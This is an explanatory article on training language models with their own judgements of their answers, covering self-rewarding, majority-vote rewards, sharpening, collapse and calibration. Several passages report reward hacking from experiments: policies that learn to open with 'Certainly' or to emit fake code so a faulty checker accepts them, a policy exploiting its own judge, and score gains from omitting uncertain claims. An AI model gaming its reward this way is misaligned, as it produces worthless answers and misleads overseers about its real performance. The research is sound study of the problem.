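# Language models' judgements of their own answers as training signals for factual accuracy and personalisation

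## How a model's judgement of its own answer becomes a training signal

A large language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from probabilities that its weights determine. After a first stage of training on huge quantities of text, developers adjust the weights further by marking some of the model's answers as better than others. These marks have usually come from human raters, answer keys or a separate scoring model built on human ratings, but they can also come from the model itself. Researchers show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, what is wrong with it or how well it suits the user, and use the response to adjust the weights. Some of this work aims to reduce factual errors, and some to fit answers to individual users. Researchers use the model's own judgements mainly because human labels are slow and expensive to collect,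 while a model can grade its answers quickly and cheaply, though its grades may be unreliable.

### One question, two answers

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question asking which well-known band played its first concert at the Boardwalk, a music club in Manchester. The correct answer is Oasis. Suppose a model answers twice, choosing its tokens with some randomness, and produces "Oasis" once and "The Stone Roses" once. In its role as the model that produces answers and is being trained, it is called the policy.

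Next, the same model judges each answer. It receives a new prompt containing the question and one of the two answers, and completes it with "True" or "False". Suppose it gives "True" a probability of 0.8 for Oasis and 0.4 for The Stone Roses. A program turns these scores into a training signal, which in this case records only that Oasis scored higher. An optimiser adjusts the model's weights to make "Oasis" more likely and "The Stone Roses" less likely. The updated model then answers a new batch of questions.

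If the two scores had been reversed, the same process would have trained the model towards the wrong answer, The Stone Roses, just as efficiently. Only an outside check, such as a known answer, a search result or a human label, would have revealed the mistake, and the basic training loop doesn't include one.

In *Self-Alignment for Factuality*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2024) built a loop of this kind and extended it to whole biographies, where one answer mixes true and false statements. An outside model, GPT-3.5-turbo, split each biography into single claims and turned each claim into a question. The model being trained then rated the truth of each claim, and the average rating became the biography's score.

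### The forms a self-judgement takes

P(True) is the probability the model gives to "True" when a True/False prompt asks it to judge a proposed answer. This verdict takes the least computation to obtain because the program reads the probability off a single output token. Zhang and colleagues found P(True) overconfident without further training, so they also trained a judge on questions with known answers before using its scores. The known answers add an outside check to a method that otherwise relies on the model's own judgement.

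To grade an answer numerically, the model in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) awards up to five points for qualities such as relevance, coverage and clarity, and writes a short justification before giving the total. The wording of the grading prompt can greatly affect how often the grades agree with human raters. With this additive prompt, the model ordered pairs of answers as human raters did 65.1% of the time. The same model did so 26.6% of the time with a different five-point prompt, which described the grades as a range of quality levels.

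Agreement among samples can serve as a training signal without a judging prompt. The program collects many answers to one question and treats the most common one as correct. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes the usual reward, which is 1 for each answer that matches the majority and 0 for the rest. But the model's most frequent answer may be wrong, as *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) points out. If six samples in ten are "The Stone Roses", those six earn the reward whether or not the answer is right. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of imperfect checkers, reports a case where only 37% of the majority answers were correct at the start of training, yet 92% of the individual rewards were. Most wrong answers didn't match the wrong majority, so they correctly scored 0. This depends on the wrong answers being scattered, so the rewards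 are much less accurate on a question with one popular wrong answer.

A self-critique is a written account of what is wrong with the answer. Unlike a score, it can point to the faulty sentence, but an optimiser cannot use it directly. Developers have to convert it into a training signal, for instance by having the model revise its answer and marking the revision as better than the original, or by scoring the severity of the listed flaws.

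The judge can also compare two answers side by side and pick one. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) gives an example prompt that includes instructions to ignore the order of the answers, their length and the names of the assistants. Such instructions suggest that these factors tend to bias the judge. A more reliable precaution against order effects is to run each comparison in both orders and treat contradictory verdicts as a tie.

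| Form | Work needed to judge four sampled answers | What it can judge |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | Four prompts, one output token each | Single claims that are true or false; longer texts only after splitting |
| Numerical grade | Four written gradings, or twelve if the judge grades each answer three times, as in Yuan and colleagues | Almost any answer, on whatever criteria the prompt lists |
| Agreement | No judging prompts, only a test of whether answers match | Short answers such as names, dates and numbers |
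| Written critique | Four critiques, then a revision or a score for each | Almost any answer, including long ones |
| Choice between two | Six comparisons, or twelve in both orders | Any two answers to one prompt, including matters of taste |

### From verdict to weights: DPO and GRPO

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced, trains on preference pairs: two answers to one prompt, one marked better. They designed it for human preferences, but the arithmetic is the same whoever did the marking. For a single pair the quantity to minimise is

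$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log R_w - \log R_l)\big), \qquad R = \frac{p_{\text{now}}}{p_{\text{start}}}$$

Here $R_w$ is the ratio for the winning answer ("Oasis") and $R_l$ the ratio for the losing one. Each ratio divides $p_{\text{now}}$, the probability the model now gives the answer, by $p_{\text{start}}$, the probability from a frozen copy made before training, so it measures how much likelier the answer has become. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as $R_w$ grows relative to $R_l$, and $\beta$ controls how strongly training keeps the model close to the frozen copy. At the start, both ratios equal 1 and the loss is about 0.69. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the value Yuan and colleagues used, doubling the probability of "Oasis" and halving that of "The Stone Roses" lowers the loss only to 0.63, so further training would keep widening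 the gap between the two answers.

DPO uses the order of the two answers and discards the margin, so P(True) scores of 0.8 and 0.4 produce the same pair as scores of 0.61 and 0.60. Another limitation is that the pairs stay fixed while the model changes, as the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) notes. Self-judging methods often get around this by sampling new answers and judging them after each round.

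Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), works with a number for every answer. The model produces a group of $G$ answers to one question, each answer receives a reward $r_i$, and the program computes

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

The result, called the advantage, measures how far an answer's reward is above or below those of the rest of its group. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If the judge accepts only "Oasis" out of four answers, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so "Oasis" gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each of the others gets about −0.58. If the judge also accepts "The Stone Roses", both names get +1, and training reinforces the wrong answer as much as the right one. Gupta and Joshi observe that GRPO amplifies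 whatever the checker accepts. If it accepts or rejects all four answers, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

Small groups lose information from the judge's scores. With only two answers, the advantages are always +1 and −1, whether the judge scored them 0.8 and 0.4 or 0.51 and 0.50. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives a related reason why GRPO often runs with far more samples per question than older methods, which is that an answer's advantage is measured only against the other answers to the same question.

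### Factual errors, and what a model can recognise

A factual error is a claim that contradicts established sources. *HalluLens* (2025) distinguishes factual errors from hallucination in the strict sense, which is text inconsistent with the user's input or the training data. A model that repeats an outdated claim from its training data makes a factual error without hallucinating.

For self-judgement, the more important distinction is between facts a model lacks and facts it has encoded but fails to produce. Calderon and colleagues tested this with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it when given the original passage up to that point, and as known only if the model correctly answered four questions about it, in two phrasings and from both directions. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% of them without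 intermediate reasoning. The encoding figure would probably be lower for most other sources, because developers favour Wikipedia as training text. Still, for facts like these, most of the remaining errors in strong models seem to be failures of recall.

That is encouraging for the loop, since recognising a name is easier than producing it. A model that can't name the band when given only the club may still recognise "Oasis" in the judging prompt. Calderon and colleagues found that reversed questions were harder for models to answer than direct ones, but no harder when the models could pick from a list. Zhang and colleagues designed their method to address this gap between what they call "knowing" and "telling". If the model lacks the fact, it has nothing to compare the answer with and can only guess whether it is right. *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?* (2025) likewise concludes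 that models can spot their own false statements when the relevant knowledge is in their weights.

Two complications limit the optimism. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, drew 1,000 answers per question from three small open models and trained a classifier on the models' internal activations to tell right answers from wrong. For 9% of the questions the classifier ranked the correct answer first although the model had never once generated it. An answer that never turns up in the samples cannot win a preference pair, however well the judge would have rated it. (The classifier also learned from labelled answers, and it separated right from wrong better than P(True) did, so its success overstates what a model's own verdict can achieve.)

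The other complication is false association. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, found that when a wrong answer rests on a strong but spurious link in the training data, the model's internal activity largely resembles that of genuine recall. If the training text mentions The Stone Roses and Manchester clubs together often enough, the link may lead the model to give a wrong answer and then judge it "True". *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) reserves "confabulation" for errors that persist through every change of prompt or sampling, which are the errors a model is least likely to catch when judging its own answers.

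### Why "suits this user" is a different kind of question

Personalisation means fitting an answer to what a particular person already knows, what they want the answer for, and how much detail they like. "Oasis" is the correct answer for everyone who asks about the Boardwalk, but the best of several true replies depends on who is asking. Someone filling in a quiz sheet needs only the name, a music journalist may want the circumstances of the gig and a source for them, and a child may need to be told who Oasis were.

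A truth score therefore depends on the question and the answer, while a suitability score also depends on the user. The grading prompt of Yuan and colleagues has fields for the question and the response but none for information about the user, so a judge using it can at most score the answer for some typical reader. To judge for one person, the prompt has to include a profile, earlier conversations or stated preferences, and the verdict can be no better than that information. Agreement among samples helps even less, since it measures which answer the model gives most often and contains no information about the user. The outside check also differs, because who played at the Boardwalk can be looked up in an encyclopaedia, while the journalist has the final say on whether a reply suited them.

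### Origins

In the first of two influential studies, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), humans still made the final judgement. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned models to summarise some aspect of a text and, using critiques that people had written, to criticise such summaries. Human reviewers who saw the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws. When people had written summaries to be deliberately misleading, reviewers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with the critiques and 27% without them. Larger models wrote more useful critiques of their own summaries, even though those summaries were harder to fault, and could use the critiques to rewrite them. It was less certain that the critiques themselves improved the rewrites, because generating several rewrites without a critique and keeping the one the model scored highest worked about as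 well, and possibly better.

Saunders and colleagues also compared two ways of using a model to choose between its own answers. One used the model's yes/no score for whether an answer had flaws, and the other used a human's assessment of how serious the model's written critique was. Choosing by the score gave better answers, and the gap did not shrink in larger models. The researchers interpreted this as a sign that models have relevant knowledge they do not express in their critiques. A self-critique may therefore omit a flaw that is reflected in the model's own probabilities.

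Anthropic's Constitutional AI, later in 2022, used model feedback to train a separate reward model that then stayed fixed. Yuan and colleagues, at Meta and New York University, removed the separate model. They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written examples and 1,630 examples of grading, then had it write four answers to each new prompt and grade each answer three times. They averaged the grades and paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest for DPO. Two such rounds raised the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by GPT-4, from 9.94% to 20.44%. Its agreement with human rankings also rose, from 78.7% of pairs to 81.7%, even though it had no further training in grading.

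The method also relied on judgements from outside the model. The examples used to train the model to grade had been filtered for agreement with human rankings, and a different model, Claude 2, compared saved versions during training to decide when to stop. The average answer more than doubled in length over the two rounds, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length and estimated quality tend to be correlated. They tried the method on only one model. Its score on Natural Questions, a test of factual question answering, fell from 35.48 to 31.86. They treat this as roughly level, but it is hardly evidence that training on a general quality grade improves accuracy.

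### Random error and systematic bias

How much a judge's mistakes matter depends on their pattern. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) defines random error as error that, among answers with the same true verdict, doesn't depend on the question or the wording of the answer. For example, a judge errs at random if it has a one in ten chance of misjudging any answer. Systematic bias depends on some feature of the question or answer, as when a judge accepts any answer that names a famous band or favours longer replies.

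Random error mostly weakens the signal. Gupta and Joshi calculate the fraction that remains as 1 minus the share of wrong answers the judge accepts (its false-positive rate) minus the share of right answers it rejects. A judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones therefore leaves half the signal, which still favours right answers. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) added random errors to the rewards in a programming task. At error rates up to 20%, average scores stayed within one percentage point of the run without added errors, though the confidence intervals allow for larger losses.

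The policy can learn to exploit a judge's bias. Egashira and colleagues planted faults in an otherwise perfect checker of arithmetic answers. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the model learned to open with that word and stopped improving. When the accepted word was "python", the model learned to write fake code with invented results, and its accuracy ended near zero, even though the checker had wrongly accepted very few answers at the start. Grading each answer three times, as Yuan and colleagues did, averages out random variation in the grades but does not remove a consistent bias, such as a preference for long answers.

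The checkers in those experiments were separate from the model. When the policy judges its own answers, even random mistakes can grow. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, used Llama-3.1-8B's own verdicts to train it to give safe answers, and randomly reversed a share of the correct verdicts, with GPT-5 as the reference for correctness. In one version the judge changed along with the policy, and in the other it was frozen. The first update was the same in both. With 15% of the correct verdicts reversed, answer quality fell by a further 12.8 points over the next two rounds when the judge changed, and by 0.1 points when it was frozen. With 80% reversed, the further losses were 48.8 and 6.0 points, respectively.

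## What theory says a model can learn from its own judgements

When one model both writes the answers and judges them, every verdict comes from the weights that produced the answer. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) sets out the limit this places on training. Let $P_t$ stand for the model's weights after round $t$, and $X$ for the capability that the training aims at. If the model makes its own training data, using only $P_t$ and random noise, then

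$$I(X; P_{t+1}) \le I(X; P_t)$$

where $I$ measures how much the weights reveal about $X$. This is a case of the data-processing inequality, a standard result in information theory: reworking data cannot add information about anything beyond it. Only something from outside the loop, such as a search result or an answer key, can raise the amount.

Yet self-trained models do sometimes improve, which is possible because a model can become more accurate without gaining information. Suppose a model is asked a question about Manchester and gives the correct answer, "Oasis", in 60% of samples and "The Stone Roses" in the other 40%. If training makes it answer "Oasis" every time, its accuracy on that question rises from 60% to 100%.

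Theorists explain the gains from training on a model's own judgements in two ways. One is that judging an answer can be easier than producing it, so the judgements draw on knowledge that the model does not use when answering. The other is that training only makes the model more likely to give the answers it already favours, which helps when those answers are right.

### The gap between generating and verifying

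Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much a model's judging could help before any training takes place. They sampled 128 answers to each question, had the model check each one, threw out those it scored badly, and compared accuracy before and after. The difference is the generation-verification gap. For one question, and a judge that simply accepts or rejects, it comes to

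$$\text{gap} = \frac{a s}{a s + (1-a)\,e} - a$$

where $a$ is the share of right answers among the samples, $s$ is the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and $e$ is its false-positive rate. If 40% of the samples are right, and the judge accepts 80% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones, then 64% of the surviving answers are right and the gap is 24 points. A judge that accepts right and wrong answers equally often leaves a gap of zero, however strict it is. Training then teaches the model to answer as the filtered samples do, so the gap is roughly what one round can gain.

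On school maths problems, the smallest models had no gap, while larger ones usually did. Song and colleagues expected no gap on trivia at any size, reasoning that a model that never learned a fact can't check it either, and their results agreed. For example, Qwen-2 72B correctly answered 41% of 3,610 questions from Natural Questions, and filtering its answers by its own verdicts changed that by less than 0.3 points. Sudoku puzzles are much easier to check than to solve, but only the largest models showed a sizeable gap on them, so a task that is easy to check in principle doesn't always produce one.

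The trivia result now looks too pessimistic as a general rule about facts. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight open models 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to recognise a fact before they could produce it. When they were then trained on unrelated facts, their ability to produce the old ones collapsed, while their ability to recognise them declined more slowly. A gap between recognition and recall therefore opens for facts a model has seen often enough to recognise but not to recall, with little or no gap for facts it has hardly seen or knows thoroughly.

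Davidson and colleagues found the same pattern in large commercial models. GPT 5.4 was right half the time when asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013. When shown scores, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the false ones. By the formula above, those rates would raise accuracy from 50% to 87%.

However, that figure depends on GPT 5.4 rejecting its own wrong answers as readily as the false scores that the researchers supplied. It would probably reject them less readily, because a model's own errors tend to be ones it finds plausible. Song and colleagues had models judge their own samples, which is the case that matters for training, whereas Davidson and colleagues did not test self-training. Models are better at recognising facts than recalling them, but only experiments can show how much of that advantage remains when a model judges its own mistakes.

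Facts that change cause a further problem. When Davidson and colleagues replaced an invented fact with a new version, the models produced only the new answer but judged both versions true. A model that judges this way rewards the outdated answer as much as the current one.

Song and colleagues also repeated the cycle of judging and training on the maths problems. The gap shrank almost to zero within two or three rounds, in models from 7 to 72 billion parameters. Single answers became more accurate, but the chance that at least one of many samples was right fell. The models lost rare correct answers along with errors, as the second explanation would predict.

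### Sharpening

In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) call this concentration of probability "sharpening". A sharpened model nearly always gives the answer that its starting version would have scored highest. The score can be any measure of the model's own certainty. Their proofs use the simplest one, the logarithm of the probability that the starting model assigns to the whole answer.

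A model may need training to give its own most probable answer because it writes one token at a time. Suppose the first token is "The" with probability 0.55 and "Oasis" with probability 0.45, and that the 0.55 then divides among The Stone Roses (0.25), The Smiths (0.20) and The Fall (0.10). Picking the likeliest token at each step leads to The Stone Roses, but scoring whole answers shows that Oasis is the likeliest. For long texts, finding the likeliest answer can be intractable, while computing the probability of a given answer stays easy. Huang and colleagues therefore describe the gain as computational, because training saves the model a search that it would otherwise have to repeat for every question.

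They also prove that the number of samples needed must grow with the average of 1 divided by the probability of the model's top answer. If that answer has a probability of one in a thousand, it takes about a thousand samples to see it once.

If sharpening only changes the probabilities of answers the model can already give, a better sampling method should achieve much the same without changing the model's weights. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a sampling method by Karan and Du that does this, and its accuracy on reasoning tasks is competitive with that of strong reinforcement learning.

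Sharpening is defined without reference to truth. Huang and colleagues assume that a model's most certain answers are also its best, and support this with experiments, mostly on reasoning tasks. The repeated version that Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) analyse in *Why Self-Rewarding Works* is also defined without reference to truth. They prove that over many rounds the model comes to put nearly all its probability on its own top answer, and that the effect of a poor starting model fades exponentially. A poor starting model here is one that is unsure of its answers, again measured by the average of 1 divided by the probability of its top answer, so a model that is always certain and always wrong gets a perfect score.

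### The theorem for majority-vote rewards

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) combines theory of this kind with a long series of training runs. RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program can check the final answer, and "unsupervised" means that the reward doesn't come from a human-made answer key. The paper divides unsupervised rewards into intrinsic and external ones. Intrinsic rewards come from the model itself, either from agreement among its samples (the majority-vote reward) or from the probabilities it gives to its tokens (certainty rewards). External rewards come from something whose reliability doesn't depend on the model, such as a proof checker, a program's test results or a body of existing text.

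For the majority-vote reward, He and colleagues work out what happens on a single question. Training maximises the average reward minus a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for drifting from a reference model. The optimum multiplies each answer's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is its reward, and then rescales the results to add up to 1. Since the majority answer earns 1 and every other answer earns 0, a majority with share $p$ ends up with

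$$p^* = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + (1-p)}$$

Suppose 60% of samples give answer A and $\beta$ is 0.5. Multiplying A's 0.6 by $e^{1/\beta}$, about 7.39, gives 4.43, while the other answers stay at 0.4. A's new share is 4.43 divided by 4.83, or about 92%. Accuracy therefore rises from 60% to 92% if A is right, but falls from 40% to 8% if A is wrong and the other 40% of samples were right.

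What repetition does depends on the reference model. In He and colleagues' theorem, each round takes the current model as its reference, so the odds on A multiply by 7.39 every time. *SIMIT* (2026), a paper on self-improving vision-language models, analyses the case where the reference stays fixed at the starting model. A correct minority still loses ground there, but further updates alone don't make the loss accumulate. For the example above, if every round reaches its optimum, the figures are:

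| Round | Share of A, reference renewed each round | Share of A, reference fixed at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 91.7% | 91.7% |
| 2 | 98.8% | 91.7% |
| 3 | 99.8% | 91.7% |

The theorem is that, with a renewed reference, the share of A approaches 100% geometrically, assuming that A keeps winning the vote and each update makes real progress. The result follows largely from the first assumption, because little can stop an answer that wins every vote from taking over. He and colleagues checked both assumptions on four maths problems, with 1,024 samples per step. The leading answers began with between 7% and 15% of the samples, and all passed 98% within 50 steps.

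Most training runs use far smaller votes, so chance affects which answer wins. If a model gives answer A 60% of the time and a single rival otherwise, the rival wins about 27% of nine-sample votes. *Co-RL* (Yang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) analyses this two-answer case and finds that the average update makes the right answer more likely if its probability is above one half, and less likely if it is below. The paper proposes training two models side by side and rewarding each for matching the other's majority. Across seven benchmarks, this improved the starting models by 3.0–7.9% on average. The second model helps only where its errors differ from the first's, and two models of the same family soon came to agree on most problems.

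Certainty rewards also sharpen the model's distribution over answers, but at a different rate. If the reward is the log-probability of the answer, Huang and colleagues' formula raises each probability to the power $1 + 1/\beta$ before rescaling. When $\beta$ is 0.5, each probability is cubed, and A rises from 60% to 77% in one round. For most of the other intrinsic rewards, He and colleagues sketch an argument that they sharpen the distribution too, but don't fully prove it.

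### A rise and then a fall

In their main experiments, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model, on about 17,000 maths problems and tested it on competition problems. At first, training with the majority-vote reward worked as well as training with an answer key, and sometimes better. The results then diverged, and under the majority-vote reward, test accuracy fell while the share of samples agreeing with the majority kept rising.

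They tried five intrinsic rewards and tuned four training settings, and performance eventually declined under nearly every combination. The most stable one lasted about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data. The default runs had no drift penalty, so the theorem describes the direction of their change better than its speed. Two surveys, *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) and *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), report the same pattern in earlier majority-vote experiments.

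The form of the decline varied with the reward. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer produced very short answers, because each extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding low entropy (next-token probabilities concentrated on a few options) produced repetitive text, because a repeated phrase is easy to predict. The decline was more gradual with majority voting. The starting model mattered more than the settings. With majority voting, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40, while a small Qwen model already trained on worked reasoning remained stable throughout.

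The overall accuracy of majority-vote rewards can stay high during such a decline. *TRUER* (2026) reports that late in training, 82% of the mistaken rewards went to wrong answers, which training then reinforces.

To test whether the early gains came from corrected errors, He and colleagues trained a model on 25 maths problems, one at a time, using a certainty reward. On 22 problems, the model only became more certain of its initial answer, whether right or wrong. Its answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one.

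### Where training did not collapse

Small training sets were an exception. Performance held steady for 600 steps with 32 or 128 problems, but collapsed with 512 or more. He and colleagues suggest that a model can memorise a few dozen answers without changing much else. The model trained on 32 problems drifted about half as far from its starting point as the one trained on 512. This makes test-time training, where a model trains on the questions it has to answer, relatively safe. On a set of 40 competition problems, accuracy rose and then levelled off, and accuracy on a second set also improved.

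Training on 32 problems chosen because the majority answer was wrong still improved results on other problems. A theory that treats each question separately can't explain this. Part of the gain may have come from formatting, because Song and colleagues found in their own experiments that some of the first-round improvement came from models learning to present answers as the test required.

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* offers a deeper reason, which is that errors largely cancel out when they differ from question to question. All questions share the same weights, and in a typical batch a question's own reward accounts for less than 1% of the change in its answers. Of 76 problems where the majority was wrong, the combined update still pushed 82% towards the right answer. When the researchers instead reversed rewards by a common rule based on length, the errors added up and ruined the update.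 They expect majority voting to fail in the same way on widely held misconceptions. Even in their maths runs, training with the true answers ended with better results than training with majority votes.

Training on a model's own judgements seems less likely to help in this way with isolated facts. Practice on one algebra problem can improve the method used on the next, but learning who played at the Boardwalk doesn't help a model work out who played at another club. The model could still carry a general habit from one factual question to another, such as preferring the more specific of two recollections, but a bad habit could cause errors across all of them.

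The last exception is self-verification. He and colleagues trained models on Countdown, a puzzle where the solution is a calculation that reaches a target number, and had each model check its own solutions under a separate prompt. Training on these verdicts worked much better than rewarding certainty. The verdicts became less accurate at around step 200, as the policy began to exploit the judge, and then recovered. He and colleagues count this among the external methods because anyone can check the arithmetic. But the verdicts still came from the model, and the smaller base model learned with only one of the two checking prompts they tried. Countdown is also close to an ideal case because a solution contains everything needed to check it, whereas checking a claim about a band's first concert requires information that isn't in the claim.

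### Factual writing and users' preferences

He and colleagues analyse only tasks with checkable answers and expressly leave out general self-rewarding methods such as that of Yuan and colleagues. Their theorem therefore does not establish whether a model that grades its own essays will collapse.

The majority-vote result is hard to apply to open-ended factual writing, because two biographies of the same person almost never match. Splitting them into single claims, as Zhang and colleagues did, makes voting possible. The 92% calculation suggests that voting would then make the claims a model usually gets right more reliable, but would also entrench common misconceptions. The calculation does not cover which claims a biography should include, so a model could raise its score by leaving out everything uncertain.

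Certainty rewards need no matching, but for long texts they are subject to Huang and colleagues' sampling limit. If no token has a probability above 0.9, the likeliest 200-token biography has a probability of less than one in a billion. Huang and colleagues also have weaker results for texts that are close to the likeliest. But a text's probability depends on its wording as well as its truth, so a true statement that can be worded in many ways may score lower than a false one with a single stock phrasing.

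The information limit applies to factual writing, whatever form the reward takes. A model that grades its own answers without an outside source cannot learn facts that its weights do not already contain.

The same applies to users' preferences. Sharpening may even do harm here, because variety in the answers isn't necessarily a mistake. Suppose 60% of the people who ask about the Boardwalk want just the name, 40% want the story of the concert, and the model's replies follow the same split. One round of sharpening at the strength used above would make 92% of the replies just the name, and most people who wanted the story would no longer get it.

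Given a profile of the user, a model may well recognise a fitting reply more easily than it can write one. Davidson and colleagues call this kind of gap aesthetic, rather than factual or computational, and note that aesthetic judgements are hard to measure objectively. Theory can predict that training will make the model settle on the reply it rates highest for a given profile, but not whether the user would have chosen that reply.

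## Experiments on whether models know when they are wrong

A model's judgements of its own answers can improve its accuracy only to the extent that it tends to score right answers higher than wrong ones. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic ran an early test of this in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), using four models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. The models had been trained only to continue text, with no further training on human ratings, and this affected the results.

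### P(True) as a measurement

The models first answered questions on trivia, arithmetic, school maths and programming, and filled in the missing last word of a passage. A second prompt repeated the question with one "proposed answer" and offered two options, (A) True and (B) False. The probability the model gave to "(A)" was its P(True). The prompt didn't identify the answer as the model's own. Answer keys, or tests for programs, showed which answers were right.

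A confidence score can be good in two separate ways. It is well calibrated if answers scored 0.7 are right about 70% of the time, and likewise for other scores. The usual measure is calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy after grouping answers by confidence. A score discriminates well if right answers get higher scores than wrong ones, regardless of their exact values. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 means the scores separate right from wrong answers no better than chance.

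Discrimination matters more than calibration for training. DPO and GRPO both depend on how answers score relative to each other, so a judge that gives right answers 0.95 and wrong ones 0.90 works as well as one that gives them 0.9 and 0.2. If 60% of the answers are right, a judge that gives every answer 0.6 is perfectly calibrated but useless for training. Calibration matters when a program accepts every answer above a fixed threshold, or when a user reads the score.

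Kadavath and colleagues found that answers to which the largest model gave a P(True) above 0.5 were much more likely to be right than its answers in general, and this difference grew with model size. Calibration depended on the prompt. It was reasonably good with 20 worked examples, but without any, P(True) tended to be near 50%. The examples helped less with telling right answers from wrong ones, so they seem mainly to have shown the model how to use the scale. They also included correct verdicts, so even this simple measurement relied on a small outside check.

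Showing the model five of its sampled answers before asking it to judge one of them also helped, though less with maths solutions and programs than with short answers. This in effect lets agreement among the samples affect its judgement.

Models of every size were better at sorting smaller models' answers into right and wrong than at sorting their own. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model's own answers may be close to the limit of its ability to tell right from wrong, or that it may be overconfident about them. Either explanation gives more reason to doubt that GPT 5.4's success with the false basketball scores supplied by Davidson and colleagues would carry over to its own mistakes.

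### Where P(True) failed

When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option of a multiple-choice question with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell sharply. Even the largest model chose the new option too rarely, and extra examples in the prompt didn't help. Picking the best of several concrete answers is evidently easier than recognising that all of them are wrong. A self-judging program has the same problem when none of its sampled answers is right, because it can still pair the highest-scoring wrong answer with the lowest-scoring one and train on the pair.

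Models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback gave probabilities that were much too extreme. Softening all the probabilities by the same amount largely fixed this on three tests. When a model judges answers as True or False, this correction never changes which of two answers scores higher, so the training may have mostly damaged calibration. Kadavath and colleagues warn that more intensive training could distort the scores in ways no simple correction would fix.

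They also trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer it correctly. They call this probability P(IK), for "I know". After training on trivia, the largest model's AUROC was 0.86 on new trivia questions but only 0.61 on the missing-word task, where it gave nearly every question a low score. Adding the missing-word task and others to the training raised the AUROC on the missing-word task to 0.85. P(IK) also rose when the prompt included relevant information, for example from 18% to 78% when a question about a rodeo hall of fame came with the relevant Wikipedia article.

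Still, much of this ability may come from recognising which questions are hard for any model. To test that, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of the same size trained on different text. The first model's average P(IK) was 0.46 on questions that only it could answer, and 0.41 on questions that only the second could answer. The second model showed a similar difference in the other direction. So P(IK) partly reflected what each model itself knew, but the effect was small. Recognising hard questions can help a model decide when to abstain, but it can't help a judge choose between "Oasis" and "The Stone Roses", since both answer the same question.

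### Measurements from 2026

Recent tests of commercial models mostly have the model state its confidence in writing instead of reading P(True) from its probabilities. The two measures can differ, so these tests don't directly update the 2022 results. But they cover the models people now use, which have had far more post-training than the models studied in 2022.

*ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions. Larger models and longer reasoning generally improved calibration, but newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones, and the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Several models with reasonable accuracy scored worse than a baseline of calibrated random guessing. Two scored better than the human tester, which is a modest standard if only one person was tested.

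*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports large differences between developers when models have to find the answer in documents. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find and mildly overconfident when it was buried. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated an average confidence of about 98 out of 100 but was right about 82% of the time. These averages leave little room for lower confidence on wrong answers. Even if every right answer had received 100, the wrong ones would still have averaged about 89.

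The overconfidence was even larger in research mathematics. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures that it rated itself at least 50% likely to settle. Its estimates averaged 62%, but it settled about 10% of the conjectures. Part of the gap probably comes from selection, because choosing problems with high estimates favours estimates that are too high. The model also made its estimates before attempting the problems, which is a different task from judging a finished proof.

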